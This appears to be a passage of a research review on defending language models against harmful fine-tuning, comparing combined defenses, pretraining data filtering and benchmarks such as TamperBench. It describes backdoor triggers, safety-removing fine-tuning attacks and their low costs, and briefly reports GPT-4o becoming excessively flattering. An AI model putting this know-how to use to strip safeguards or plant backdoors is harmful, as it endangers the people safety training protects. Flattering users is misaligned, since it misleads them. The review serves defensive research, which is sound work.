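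The results suggest that this is because a safer starting point helps more when the model stays close to it. After fine-tuning on a file with no harmful examples, the model hardened with Vaccine scored 26.6% and the ordinary one 34.6%, a lead of 8 points for the hardened model. When 5% of the file was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning reduced that lead to less than a point (48.5% against 49.1%). With Lisa, which holds the model near its starting weights, the hardened model kept a lead of 6 to 8 points when 5 to 20% of the file was harmful.

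The same reasoning applies to Booster, which makes harmful examples hard to learn near the released weights but offers little guarantee farther from them. On a file of 2,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, the harmful score was 58.6% with no defense, 38.5% with Booster and 9.8% with Lisa. With both defenses, it was 2.0%, the same as on a file half that size. Lisa seems to make up for Booster's main weakness, which is that it becomes less effective as the number of harmful examples grows.

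#### The costs also accumulate

In the Booster test, accuracy on the math problems was 15.6% with undefended fine-tuning, 18.1% with Booster, 12.0% with Lisa and 13.8% with both. A provider that already uses Booster would therefore lose about 4 points of accuracy by adding Lisa, but the harmful score would fall from 11.5% to 1.9%. The effect on accuracy depends on the model. Adding Lisa lowered accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.1% with Qwen2-7B, and raised it with Gemma 2 9B.

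On film reviews, Vaccine lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, Lisa by 0.6 and the two together by 1.4. The accuracy losses were almost exactly additive, while the safety gains were more than additive. But the model with both defenses still gave harmful answers to about a third of harmful prompts, which is far too many for deployment.

#### Filtering first

On average, the filter and Lisa together came close to both predictions, which differ by less than a point, but adding Lisa helped more when more of the data was harmful. When 10% of the 5,000 examples were harmful, the filter lowered the harmful score from 46.2% to 35.0%, and adding Lisa lowered it only slightly further, to 34.2%. When 80% were harmful, the filter alone left the score at 43.2%, and adding Lisa lowered it to 35.5%.

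The filter is the BeaverTails classifier, and its error rates explain much of this. It would leave about 39 of the 500 harmful examples in the first file, or about 1% of the remaining data. In the second file, it would leave about 308 of 4,000. That file had few harmless examples to begin with, so the remaining data would still be about 24% harmful. A second defense helps most when the first leaves a lot of harmful data in place.

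The pair also had little room to improve. In another test in the same paper, a model trained only on safe data still had a harmful score of 33.8%, so 34.2% is probably close to the best any defense could achieve with that model. The comparison is rough because the undefended scores in the two tests differ by about 5 points. Still, a pair that seems to fall short of a prediction may already have reached the score the model had before fine-tuning.

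### A defense designed for two stages

*Antibody*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, combines hardening with a method that reweights the customer's examples during fine-tuning. Its two stages depend on each other, whereas Booster and Lisa were developed separately.

The hardening stage uses Booster's kind of penalty, on the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step. Booster gives this penalty a fixed strength. Antibody recalculates the strength at every step, with g_align for the gradient on refusals, g_sharp for the gradient of the penalty and a for the minimum progress required:

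λ = max{0, (a − g_sharp · g_align) / ‖g_sharp‖²}

If learning the refusals already reduces the penalty enough, λ is zero. Suppose instead that g_align = (1, 0), g_sharp = (−1, 2) and a = 1. The two gradients conflict, with a dot product of −1, so λ = (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. The combined gradient is (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 2) = (0.6, 0.8). It makes exactly the required progress on the penalty and stays as close as possible to the refusal gradient.

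In the second stage, the model itself judges the customer's examples. For each request x with training answer y, Antibody compares the probability π of that answer with the probability of a stock refusal, then converts the scores in a batch into weights that sum to 1:

rᵢ = log[π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(refusal | xᵢ)]

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ/τ)

The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, they are proportional to the probability ratios. If a batch has three examples whose answers are 8, 2 and 0.1 times as likely as a refusal, their weights are 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. The third example is probably harmful, since a refusal is ten times as likely as its answer, and its small weight means it has almost no effect on training.

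This method needs no safe examples during the customer's job, but it works only while the model still refuses. If some harmful examples get through and weaken its refusals, the next harmful examples receive higher weights and do more damage. Antibody therefore adds a third component to the hardening stage, which trains the model to keep giving refusals a high probability after a simulated harmful step. The example weights should then remain reliable after some drift.

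#### How much each part contributes

The researchers added the parts one at a time rather than removing each from the full method. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them math problems and 20% harmful, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Version | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 23.94% | 10.90% |
| Hardening penalty | 13.02% | 16.00% |
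| Hardening penalty and reweighting | 4.44% | 13.83% |
| All three parts | 1.24% | 15.07% |

Each addition helped, but the table can't show whether hardening and reweighting are additive, because the researchers didn't test reweighting alone. By the formulas, a score of 15.4% for reweighting alone would mean that the two are additive, 8.2% that they are independent, and anything below 4.44% that they interfere. Interference seems unlikely, since the weights rely on refusals that hardening is supposed to preserve, but testing reweighting alone would take little compute.

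#### Comparison with other defenses

Antibody's harmful score stayed between 0.95% and 1.29% as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rose from zero to 25%. At 25%, Lisa scored 8.16% and Booster 13.49%. On the math problems, Antibody's accuracy averaged 15.1%, compared with 16.2% for Booster and 11.3% for undefended training. When the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 passes, Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10%, while Booster's rose sharply.

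Antibody did worst on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions where Booster had also done badly. It scored 24.2%, against 11.4% for Lisa, with similar task performance. The test used a single seed, so the exact gap is uncertain.

*Antibody* compares its two-stage defense only with defenses that act at one stage, and so omits the obvious comparison, Booster combined with Lisa. In the earlier Booster tests, that pair scored 1.8% on the same task with the same harmful share, close to Antibody's 1.24%. The attack in those tests was stronger, with an undefended score of 40.0% rather than 23.9%. The tests also differed in batch size and prompts, so they don't show whether a purpose-built combination is better than two existing defenses used together.

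### Two hardening methods in one model

Defenses that act at the same stage can also be combined. Vaccine and Booster both act before fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues merged them by adding Booster's penalty to Vaccine's loss, which is computed on perturbed activations. They used only 500 safety examples, a tenth of their usual number. Averaged over five file sizes, the harmful score was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. Task accuracy was 0.7 points lower with both than with Booster alone.

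Adding Vaccine to Booster helped most when the attack was weakest. With 500 fine-tuning examples, it lowered Booster's score from 12.2% to 6.0%. With 2,500, which included enough harmful data to overwhelm both methods, it lowered the score only from 71.8% to 68.7%.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (September 2026) tests a similar hybrid called VaccineBooster. The researchers hardened Llama-2-7B in three ways and fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples. They then separately measured how often each version refused and how harmful its answers were, using OpenAI's moderation score for harmfulness, where lower is safer.

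| Method | Refusal rate after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

The hybrid did better than both of its components on the moderation score but worse than either on refusal rate, and the second result would count as interference. The researchers suggest that perturbing activations mainly changes the content of the model's answers, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves its tendency to refuse. A method that does both in one training step may have to give up some of each effect.

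The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The test used only ten prompts, so the refusal rates of 50% and 20% differ by three answers, and the hybrid's two runs differed by two. The finding about content has somewhat better support. The moderation score fell from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily, as the researchers raised the strength of the activation perturbation from 0.5 to 4. The strength of Booster's penalty had no clear effect on refusals.

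That may be because the penalty was barely active. The hybrid used a λ, the constant that controls the penalty, of 0.001, whereas Booster's default is 5. In Booster's own tests, lowering λ to 0.1 raised the harmful score from 8.3% to 25.6%. The version labeled "Booster only" could therefore be close to ordinary safety training, since its λ is a hundred times smaller still. The study did not test an undefended model, which would settle the question.

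### The combinations nobody has tested

None of these studies tests every on-off combination of hardening, a data-side defense and repair, which would take eight fine-tuned models for each attack and seed. None adds a filter or a repair method to a hardened model either. The Lisa paper applied its filter to a model with ordinary safety training, and Buffer-and-Reinforce, which acts before, during and after fine-tuning, is a single design whose parts depend on one another.

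In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues list combining defenses across stages as an open problem. They describe the result for Vaccine and Lisa as preliminary evidence of additive gains, and ask which pairs reinforce each other and which are redundant. Their own cross-stage experiments can't answer that question because they pair a defense from one stage with an attack from another, but they do show what could go wrong.

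A later defense can damage a mostly safe model. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama 3.2 3B base model so that a long phrase in the style of Shakespeare made it comply with harmful requests. They then applied Antidote, which repairs a model by deleting weights that matter for harmful text. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 64% to 98% with the trigger phrase and from 4% to 88% without it. On the instruction-tuned version, Antidote lowered compliance with the trigger from 84% to 44% and did not cause this damage.

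### Why shared blind spots limit the gain

The multiplication rule is attractive because it promises so much. Two defenses that each let through 20% of attacks would together let through 4%, and three would let through 0.8%. But the rule assumes that an attack that gets past one defense is no more likely than any other to get past the next. In general,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

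Suppose two defenses each fail against 20% of attacks, including the same 15% that neither can detect or resist. Each then fails against about 6% of the remaining attacks. If those remaining failures are independent, both defenses fail on only about another 0.3% of all attacks. The combined failure rate is therefore about 15.3%, rather than the 4% expected if all failures were independent. A third defense with the same weakness and failure rate would lower it only to about 15.0%.

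EmbedX, one of the attacks in the survey, exploits this kind of blind spot. It alters the embedding layer, the part of a model that turns each token into numbers, so that a token such as "cf" makes the model classify a text with the attacker's chosen label. Li and colleagues applied it to three models after treating each one with Vaccine, RepNoise or BackdoorAlign. The trigger tokens still worked at least 98% of the time in all nine cases. Safe LoRA, a repair method, removed the backdoor completely in one of six cases. Antidote had almost no effect on the Llama models.

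Li and colleagues tested the defenses one at a time against EmbedX, an attack that makes a model mislabel text rather than answer harmful requests. The defenses failed because none of them corrects the embeddings that EmbedX alters. According to Li and colleagues, the early-stage defenses protect the model's intermediate layers, Safe LoRA changes only the LoRA weights, and Antidote deletes weights only in layers other than the embeddings. Using all of them together would therefore probably achieve little more than using one.

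Data-side defenses can also miss the same attacks. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ten harmless questions about subjects such as building a birdhouse, in two rounds with different answers, until the models overfitted. The refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3 4B. Two content classifiers in a row would be no better than one against this attack, because neither would find anything harmful to remove.

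#### Blind spots in the tests themselves

The encouraging results for Booster and Lisa may overstate how well the pair would work against other kinds of harm. Booster's simulated attack, Lisa's safe examples, the attacker's harmful examples and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails or an extended version of it, so both defenses used data about the same kind of harm they were tested on. If an attacker used a different kind, both could weaken at once, and the measured scores would not show how well one makes up for the other's failures.

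Every test of combined defenses described here also fine-tuned the model at a similar learning rate, either 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. The exception was Antibody's separate check of higher rates, where its harmful score began to rise significantly at 10⁻⁴. Vaccine and Lisa each gave almost no protection at 10⁻³ in the tests of Antidote. If the learning rate is too high for Lisa to hold the model near its starting point, the protection Vaccine gave the model beforehand is lost as well, so both defenses fail for the same reason.

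Defenses with different weaknesses are better candidates for layering. In the GradShield tests, for example, Llama Guard did well on openly harmful data and SafeInstr did well on identity-shift examples. If the two worked independently, using both would give an attack success rate of about 0.07 on the openly harmful data and 0.06 on the identity-shift examples. Most of the benefit would come from covering both kinds of attack, since on each kind the pair would do little better than the stronger defense alone. Hu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this pair, and BackdoorAlign's result on the list data is a reason to test the pair before relying on these estimates.

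## Which defenses remain possible when users control the data and the training?

In most of the tests so far, a provider ran the fine-tuning and could apply whatever defense it liked. *TamperBench* tests models whose weights anyone can download, and it concentrates on hardening because no provider is in charge of such models. Its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Data-side defenses and repair work only if someone applies them during or after fine-tuning.
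2. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people fine-tune and share the model without oversight, and the developer can't make them apply anything.
3. So the only defenses left are those the developer built into the weights before release.

This claim is right about what a developer can enforce. But many people who download an open model want it to be safe, so they may still filter the data or repair the model afterwards. *TamperBench* itself distinguishes accidental tampering, in which someone weakens a model's refusals while adapting it for an ordinary purpose, from malicious tampering. The table shows who can apply each defense in four situations.

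| Situation | Hardening | Data-side defenses | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service, user supplies only data | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Fine-tuning service, user also chooses training settings | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Open weights, well-meaning holder | Developer, before release | Holder | Holder, or a company that later deploys the model |
| Open weights, malicious holder | Developer, before release | Nobody | Nobody |

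### Fine-tuning services

If the support firm only uploads a file, the provider can start from a hardened model, clean the firm's data and repair the model afterwards. However, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* notes that privacy rules or contracts may stop a provider from inspecting all of a customer's data. It adds that a provider who finds a damaged model may not know which examples caused the damage, or whether the customer will fine-tune the same model again. Hardening and one-shot repair avoid the privacy problem because neither uses the customer's file.

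The provider can still use all of these defenses if it lets the firm choose its training settings, but high learning rates make several of them less reliable. The provider should therefore cap the settings at values it has tested.

Choices other than the learning rate also matter. According to OpenAI's guide, customers can start a job from a model they have already fine-tuned, so damage too small to fail a check could build up over several jobs. OpenAI also saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of the last three passes through the data. A provider that offers checkpoints has to test every one that a customer could deploy. Microsoft says that when a customer pauses a job, the checkpoint can be deployed only after a safety evaluation.

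#### What OpenAI and Microsoft offer in late 2026

OpenAI's fine-tuning service will stop accepting new jobs in January 2027. On July 2, 2026, OpenAI closed the service to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. The guide lists three versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI scheduled the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

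Microsoft still offers fine-tuning on its Foundry platform. In a February 2026 post, it recommended fine-tuning to businesses that want answers to be consistent and follow their policies, which prompting alone may not achieve.

Both companies say they test the finished model. OpenAI's test covers 13 categories, including instructions for self-harm, advice on illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. If a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed and suggests using this to improve the training data. Microsoft evaluates the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

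If a training file fails Microsoft's screening, Microsoft charges the customer nothing and sends a message listing the types of harm and requesting corrected data. OpenAI may screen files too, though the evidence for how its checks work now is weak, consisting of thread titles from 2025 on its community forum. Some mention an "unsafe training file", and in one a user asks why a file that had passed the public Moderation tool was still rejected.

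After a failed check, the support firm might learn, for example, that its file contains violent content, but would have to find the 100 bad conversations itself. A hostile customer would get the same information and could use it to work out what the check detects.

It is worth testing both the training file and the fine-tuned model because each test can catch what the other misses. Identity-shift examples look harmless in a file, but testing the model can reveal that training on them made it comply with harmful requests. Both tests could miss a backdoor if the training examples look innocent and the test prompts don't contain the trigger.

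### Well-meaning holders of open weights

If the support firm downloads an open model and trains it on its own computers, it can still run Llama Guard over its 1,000 conversations, mix in safe examples and finish with a one-shot repair. It can also read its own file, which privacy rules might stop a provider from doing.

The firm can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that such tools are valuable to release alongside an open model, although anyone who has the model can easily disable them. This weakness matters less when the firm wants a safe product, because it then has no reason to disable them.

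The *TamperBench* conclusion is therefore too strong for this firm, which can voluntarily filter its data and repair its model. It is also too strong for a company that deploys a model someone else fine-tuned, because that company can test and repair the model first. However, the realignment study found that whether the repair succeeds depends partly on how the previous owner trained the model.

The developer can no longer be sure that these things will happen. A firm may not notice that its model's refusals have weakened. The developer can't correct the problem later either. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would remain in use.

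### Malicious holders of open weights

Someone who wants a model to give harmful answers won't filter harmful examples out of the training data or repair the model afterwards. They can remove any external filter, choose the learning rate and start again from the original weights whenever an attempt fails. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The *TamperBench* conclusion applies fully in this setting.

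A developer could avoid giving users full control by not releasing the whole model. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which the user runs some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own server. The developer can then monitor use and cut off access. But the two computers have to communicate for every token, which slows generation, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues treat split deployment as a possible step before full release, since a model that users can't run by themselves isn't open in the usual sense.

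Even defenses built into the weights can only make an attack harder, because, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can try to make that fine-tuning more burdensome by hardening the model or, long before they release the weights, by controlling their own training data.

### Filtering the pre-training data

Developers can remove documents about a dangerous subject before pre-training, and this defense stays with the model after release. The model may never acquire the knowledge that safety training would otherwise teach it to withhold, in which case anyone who downloads the weights and wants the model to have that knowledge must supply it.

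In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested pretraining data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the unfiltered data and the others from filtered versions. They filtered the data to try to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, biological facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons.

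The full filter has two stages:

1. Search every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Keep any document that contains fewer than two of them.
2. Give the remaining documents to a small classifier that judges their meaning, and remove those it scores as too risky.

The first stage, a simple text search, let through about 92% of the pre-training documents. The classifier read only the rest, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, about 8% of the total. Many of those documents must have been harmless, but O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

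O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on this kind of knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original exam, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

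#### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subjects. The longest attacks took 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a hardening method that trains a model to scramble its activations for harmful text.

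The difference was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. This matters for well-meaning users, who can undo a safeguard without trying to but are unlikely to teach a model about biological weapons by accident.

#### Combining filtering with circuit breaking

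Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, but models with circuit breaking did not, because that method interferes with how a model processes such text, wherever the text comes from.

The two methods therefore protect against different attacks. Together, they also resisted two other attacks better than either did alone: putting solved examples in the prompt and altering the model's activations while it was running. But every combination failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. This failure is less serious than it seems, because an attacker who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats it.

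O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information, then trained models on the false versions, hoping they would learn the mistakes. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the exam score, perhaps because the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### How much it costs to put the knowledge back

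Later studies are less encouraging about how long the protection lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method removes individual medical words and phrases and leaves the rest of the text. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

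They also counted the fine-tuning tokens an attacker would need to match the unfiltered model on medical text. Overcoming word-level filtering took 13 times as many tokens as overcoming unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from an unfiltered model after pre-training. Overcoming document-level filtering took only 1.5 times as many, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents.

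In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most strongly medical 20% of the data. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, they also took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. RepNoise uses a similar penalty, but only after pre-training, when the model already has the knowledge. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

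| Model size (parameters) | Filtering by document | Filtering by word | Filtering by document, then unlearning | Filtering by document, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 for the largest model. It barely affected performance on general text, though the model became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. But when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the suppressed model eventually did at least as well on medical exam questions as the one filtered by word, so suppression no longer had an advantage on that test.

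These token counts are small. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 32,768 tokens per training step, and at that rate 0.10 million tokens would take about 3 steps and 2.09 million about 64. *Deep Ignorance* reported resistance to 10,000 steps, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens only until the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. A model may achieve this partly by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary, which is easier than learning the facts that an exam tests. Their unfiltered model was also much smaller and trained on far less text than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so an attacker probably had less knowledge to restore.

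#### The price of an attack

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost in dollars in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Someone could misuse them to design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good with other proteins.

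Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end GPU and cost $47 to $79. The fine-tuning used less than half a percent of the computing used for pre-training, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

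O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and exams, which cover other subjects as well as biology, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble. This is plausible for laboratory know-how that few people have written down, but not for viral proteins, since the sequences that Maiwald and colleagues removed came from a public database. The protection that filtering gives therefore depends on how hard it is to find the removed material elsewhere.

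### Why filtering doesn't protect refusals

Filtering the pre-training data is meant to leave a model with little to offer if it complies with a harmful request, whereas the other defenses are meant to keep it refusing. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no safety training or other instruction training, so they hadn't learned to refuse, and the experiments couldn't show whether filtering preserves refusals.

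If a malicious user fine-tunes a filtered model until it answers everything, the model might try to explain how to make a virus more infectious but get the biology wrong. It would probably still do well at writing a threatening letter or a message that tricks someone into revealing a password, because both need only ordinary writing skills, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the model.

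Experiments with toxic text are consistent with this. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered harmful and toxic text from the pre-training data, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that developers can filter out precise facts because these come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

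Filtering doesn't always work, even when the aim is to remove knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite research in which it had little effect on narrow scientific topics, and a test in which one version of it didn't work for gpt-oss.

Filtering can also affect how easily a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data filtered by word refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained on data filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the model filtered by word simply learned to recognize unfamiliar vocabulary. That would help a developer teach a model to refuse questions on a subject removed from its data, but the experiment didn't test whether the refusals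 survive harmful fine-tuning. To preserve refusals in a model that a malicious user controls, a developer still has to rely on hardening.

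## Does hardening hold when the user keeps training?

A hardened model has to withstand training that its developer never sees, so tests in which the developer chooses the attack are weak evidence of durability. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the published tests of two methods, RepNoise and TAR, on the models their creators released. The researchers used only fine-tuning attacks, which both methods are claimed to resist.

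### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

In its original evaluation, RepNoise kept harmfulness at 0.12 after an attack that raised the undefended model's to 0.73. The evaluation code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so the attack had no randomness. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the hardened model almost as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker could beat the defense by repeating the attack a few times with shuffled data.

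Qi and colleagues tested a TAR model that is supposed to lack knowledge useful for biological weapons. Before any attack, it scored about 25% on the WMDP-Bio exam, no better than guessing. In the TAR paper's own tests, two of the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated had failed completely and a third had raised the score to about 45%. When they ran each attack with five random seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the score of the original model without TAR.

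Small technical choices affected the results as much as luck did. Both defenses did worse when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used public trainer. TAR also failed consistently under a learning-rate schedule that kept the first few steps small. With the original schedules, its gradients became extremely large in those steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. TAR's resistance may therefore have come largely from unstable training, which an attacker can correct.

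The knowledge also came back after training on unrelated data. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text whose content the developers had meant it to keep restored much of its score on the weapons exam. Unrelated text can't teach a model information it has lost, so both methods must have suppressed the information without removing it. An earlier TAR model's exam score rose from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers. The next version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

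The TAR paper reports an average result across 28 attacks. It also reports that two of the attacks used LoRA and that both succeeded. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%. That would look like success, even though an attacker would choose LoRA and reach 65%.

### Searching for the worst case

*TamperBench* searches for attacks instead of relying on those a developer chose. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. It tests each model against nine attacks of four kinds: fine-tuning on harmless text, fine-tuning on harmful answers, fine-tuning that also teaches the model to respond to a jailbreak, and disturbing the model's internal representations while it runs.

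For every attack except the last kind, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, including the learning rate and a training length of up to 1,024 steps. The benchmark then kept the combination with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. The harmful fine-tuning attacks used 1,350 examples.

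That limit excludes attacks that only appear to work. Without it, the search reached a higher harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B, but the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. A model with such reduced capability may comply with every request but give answers that are of little use.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack while staying within the limit. Picking the maximum of many trials favors lucky runs, but an attacker can also keep the luckiest run. The result seems to extend to larger models, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in a shorter search with only 64 harmful examples.

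Among the hardened models, TAR did best. Its worst score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The benefit was larger when measured by a second judge, a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT ratings. On that measure, TAR averaged 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76.

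TAR also made the model much less capable before any attack. Its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the gap comes from formatting, because the TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, but the score rose only to 0.24 when a language model graded the answers by content. Since the 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, an attacker who broke TAR would get a harmful but considerably weaker model.

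*TamperBench* also applied seven hardening methods to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Booster, SDD and two others ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. SDD is meant to ruin a model that someone trains on harmful data, but the search evidently found ways to train the model that left its abilities mostly intact. T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that perturbs only some layers, lowered MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to below 0.10, but the attacked models averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

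### What changes when training is short

Several of these methods were designed to resist weaker attacks than the ones in *TamperBench*, so the benchmark also includes a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that is 2% harmful. The researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, then searched again for the best attack on the tuned models.

With tuned settings, Booster cut the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. Tuned TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In most cases, tuning also reduced the capability lost to the defense. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14 with default settings and by 0.08 after tuning. After the full-strength attack, however, every tuned model still scored at least 0.82.

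A fine-tuning service can limit its customers' jobs to something like the weakened attack. At the benchmark's batch size of 16, 64 steps cover about 1,000 examples, of which about 20 would be harmful. The support firm's file has about five times as many, with 100 harmful conversations among 1,000. If the provider first ran the file through a classifier with the BeaverTails error rates, about 8 harmful conversations would remain among 875, and one pass through all 875 would take 55 steps. By these estimates, the filtered job would be milder than the attack that tuned Booster resisted on Qwen3-8B.

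This is a reason to test the pair, which nobody has published a test of yet. The benefit varied so much between models that the provider would have to tune the defense for its own. A limit of one pass might be too strict for customers who need longer training. The filter would also miss data that does harm without looking harmful.

Longer fine-tuning runs are much riskier. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in *Safety Anchor* on 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them harmful, for 20 passes, or about 625 steps. The harmful score was 67.8% without a defense, 59.8% with Booster and 61.4% with Vaccine. The comparison is somewhat unfair because both methods ran on their official settings without tuning, but neither brought the score close to a safe level.

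### Three passes over 9,000 harmful examples

*TamperBench* varied the attack settings and capped the number of steps. Zloczower and colleagues fixed the attack and let training continue, to test whether defenses that work at first keep working. They hardened Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β with each of six methods: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. SAM-unlearning trains a model to forget harmful answers in a way that should survive small changes to its weights.

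They then fine-tuned every model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. With six methods and four models, this made 72 runs. They measured harmfulness on 1,000 new prompts and general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions at 21 points in each run.

All 72 models ended more harmful than they were at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from a slight 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six hardened models ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's score of 0.528. These scores come from the small judge that imitates StrongREJECT, which tends to give attacked models lower scores than the language-model judge used for *TamperBench*'s main results, so 0.528 here does not indicate a milder outcome than 0.74 there.

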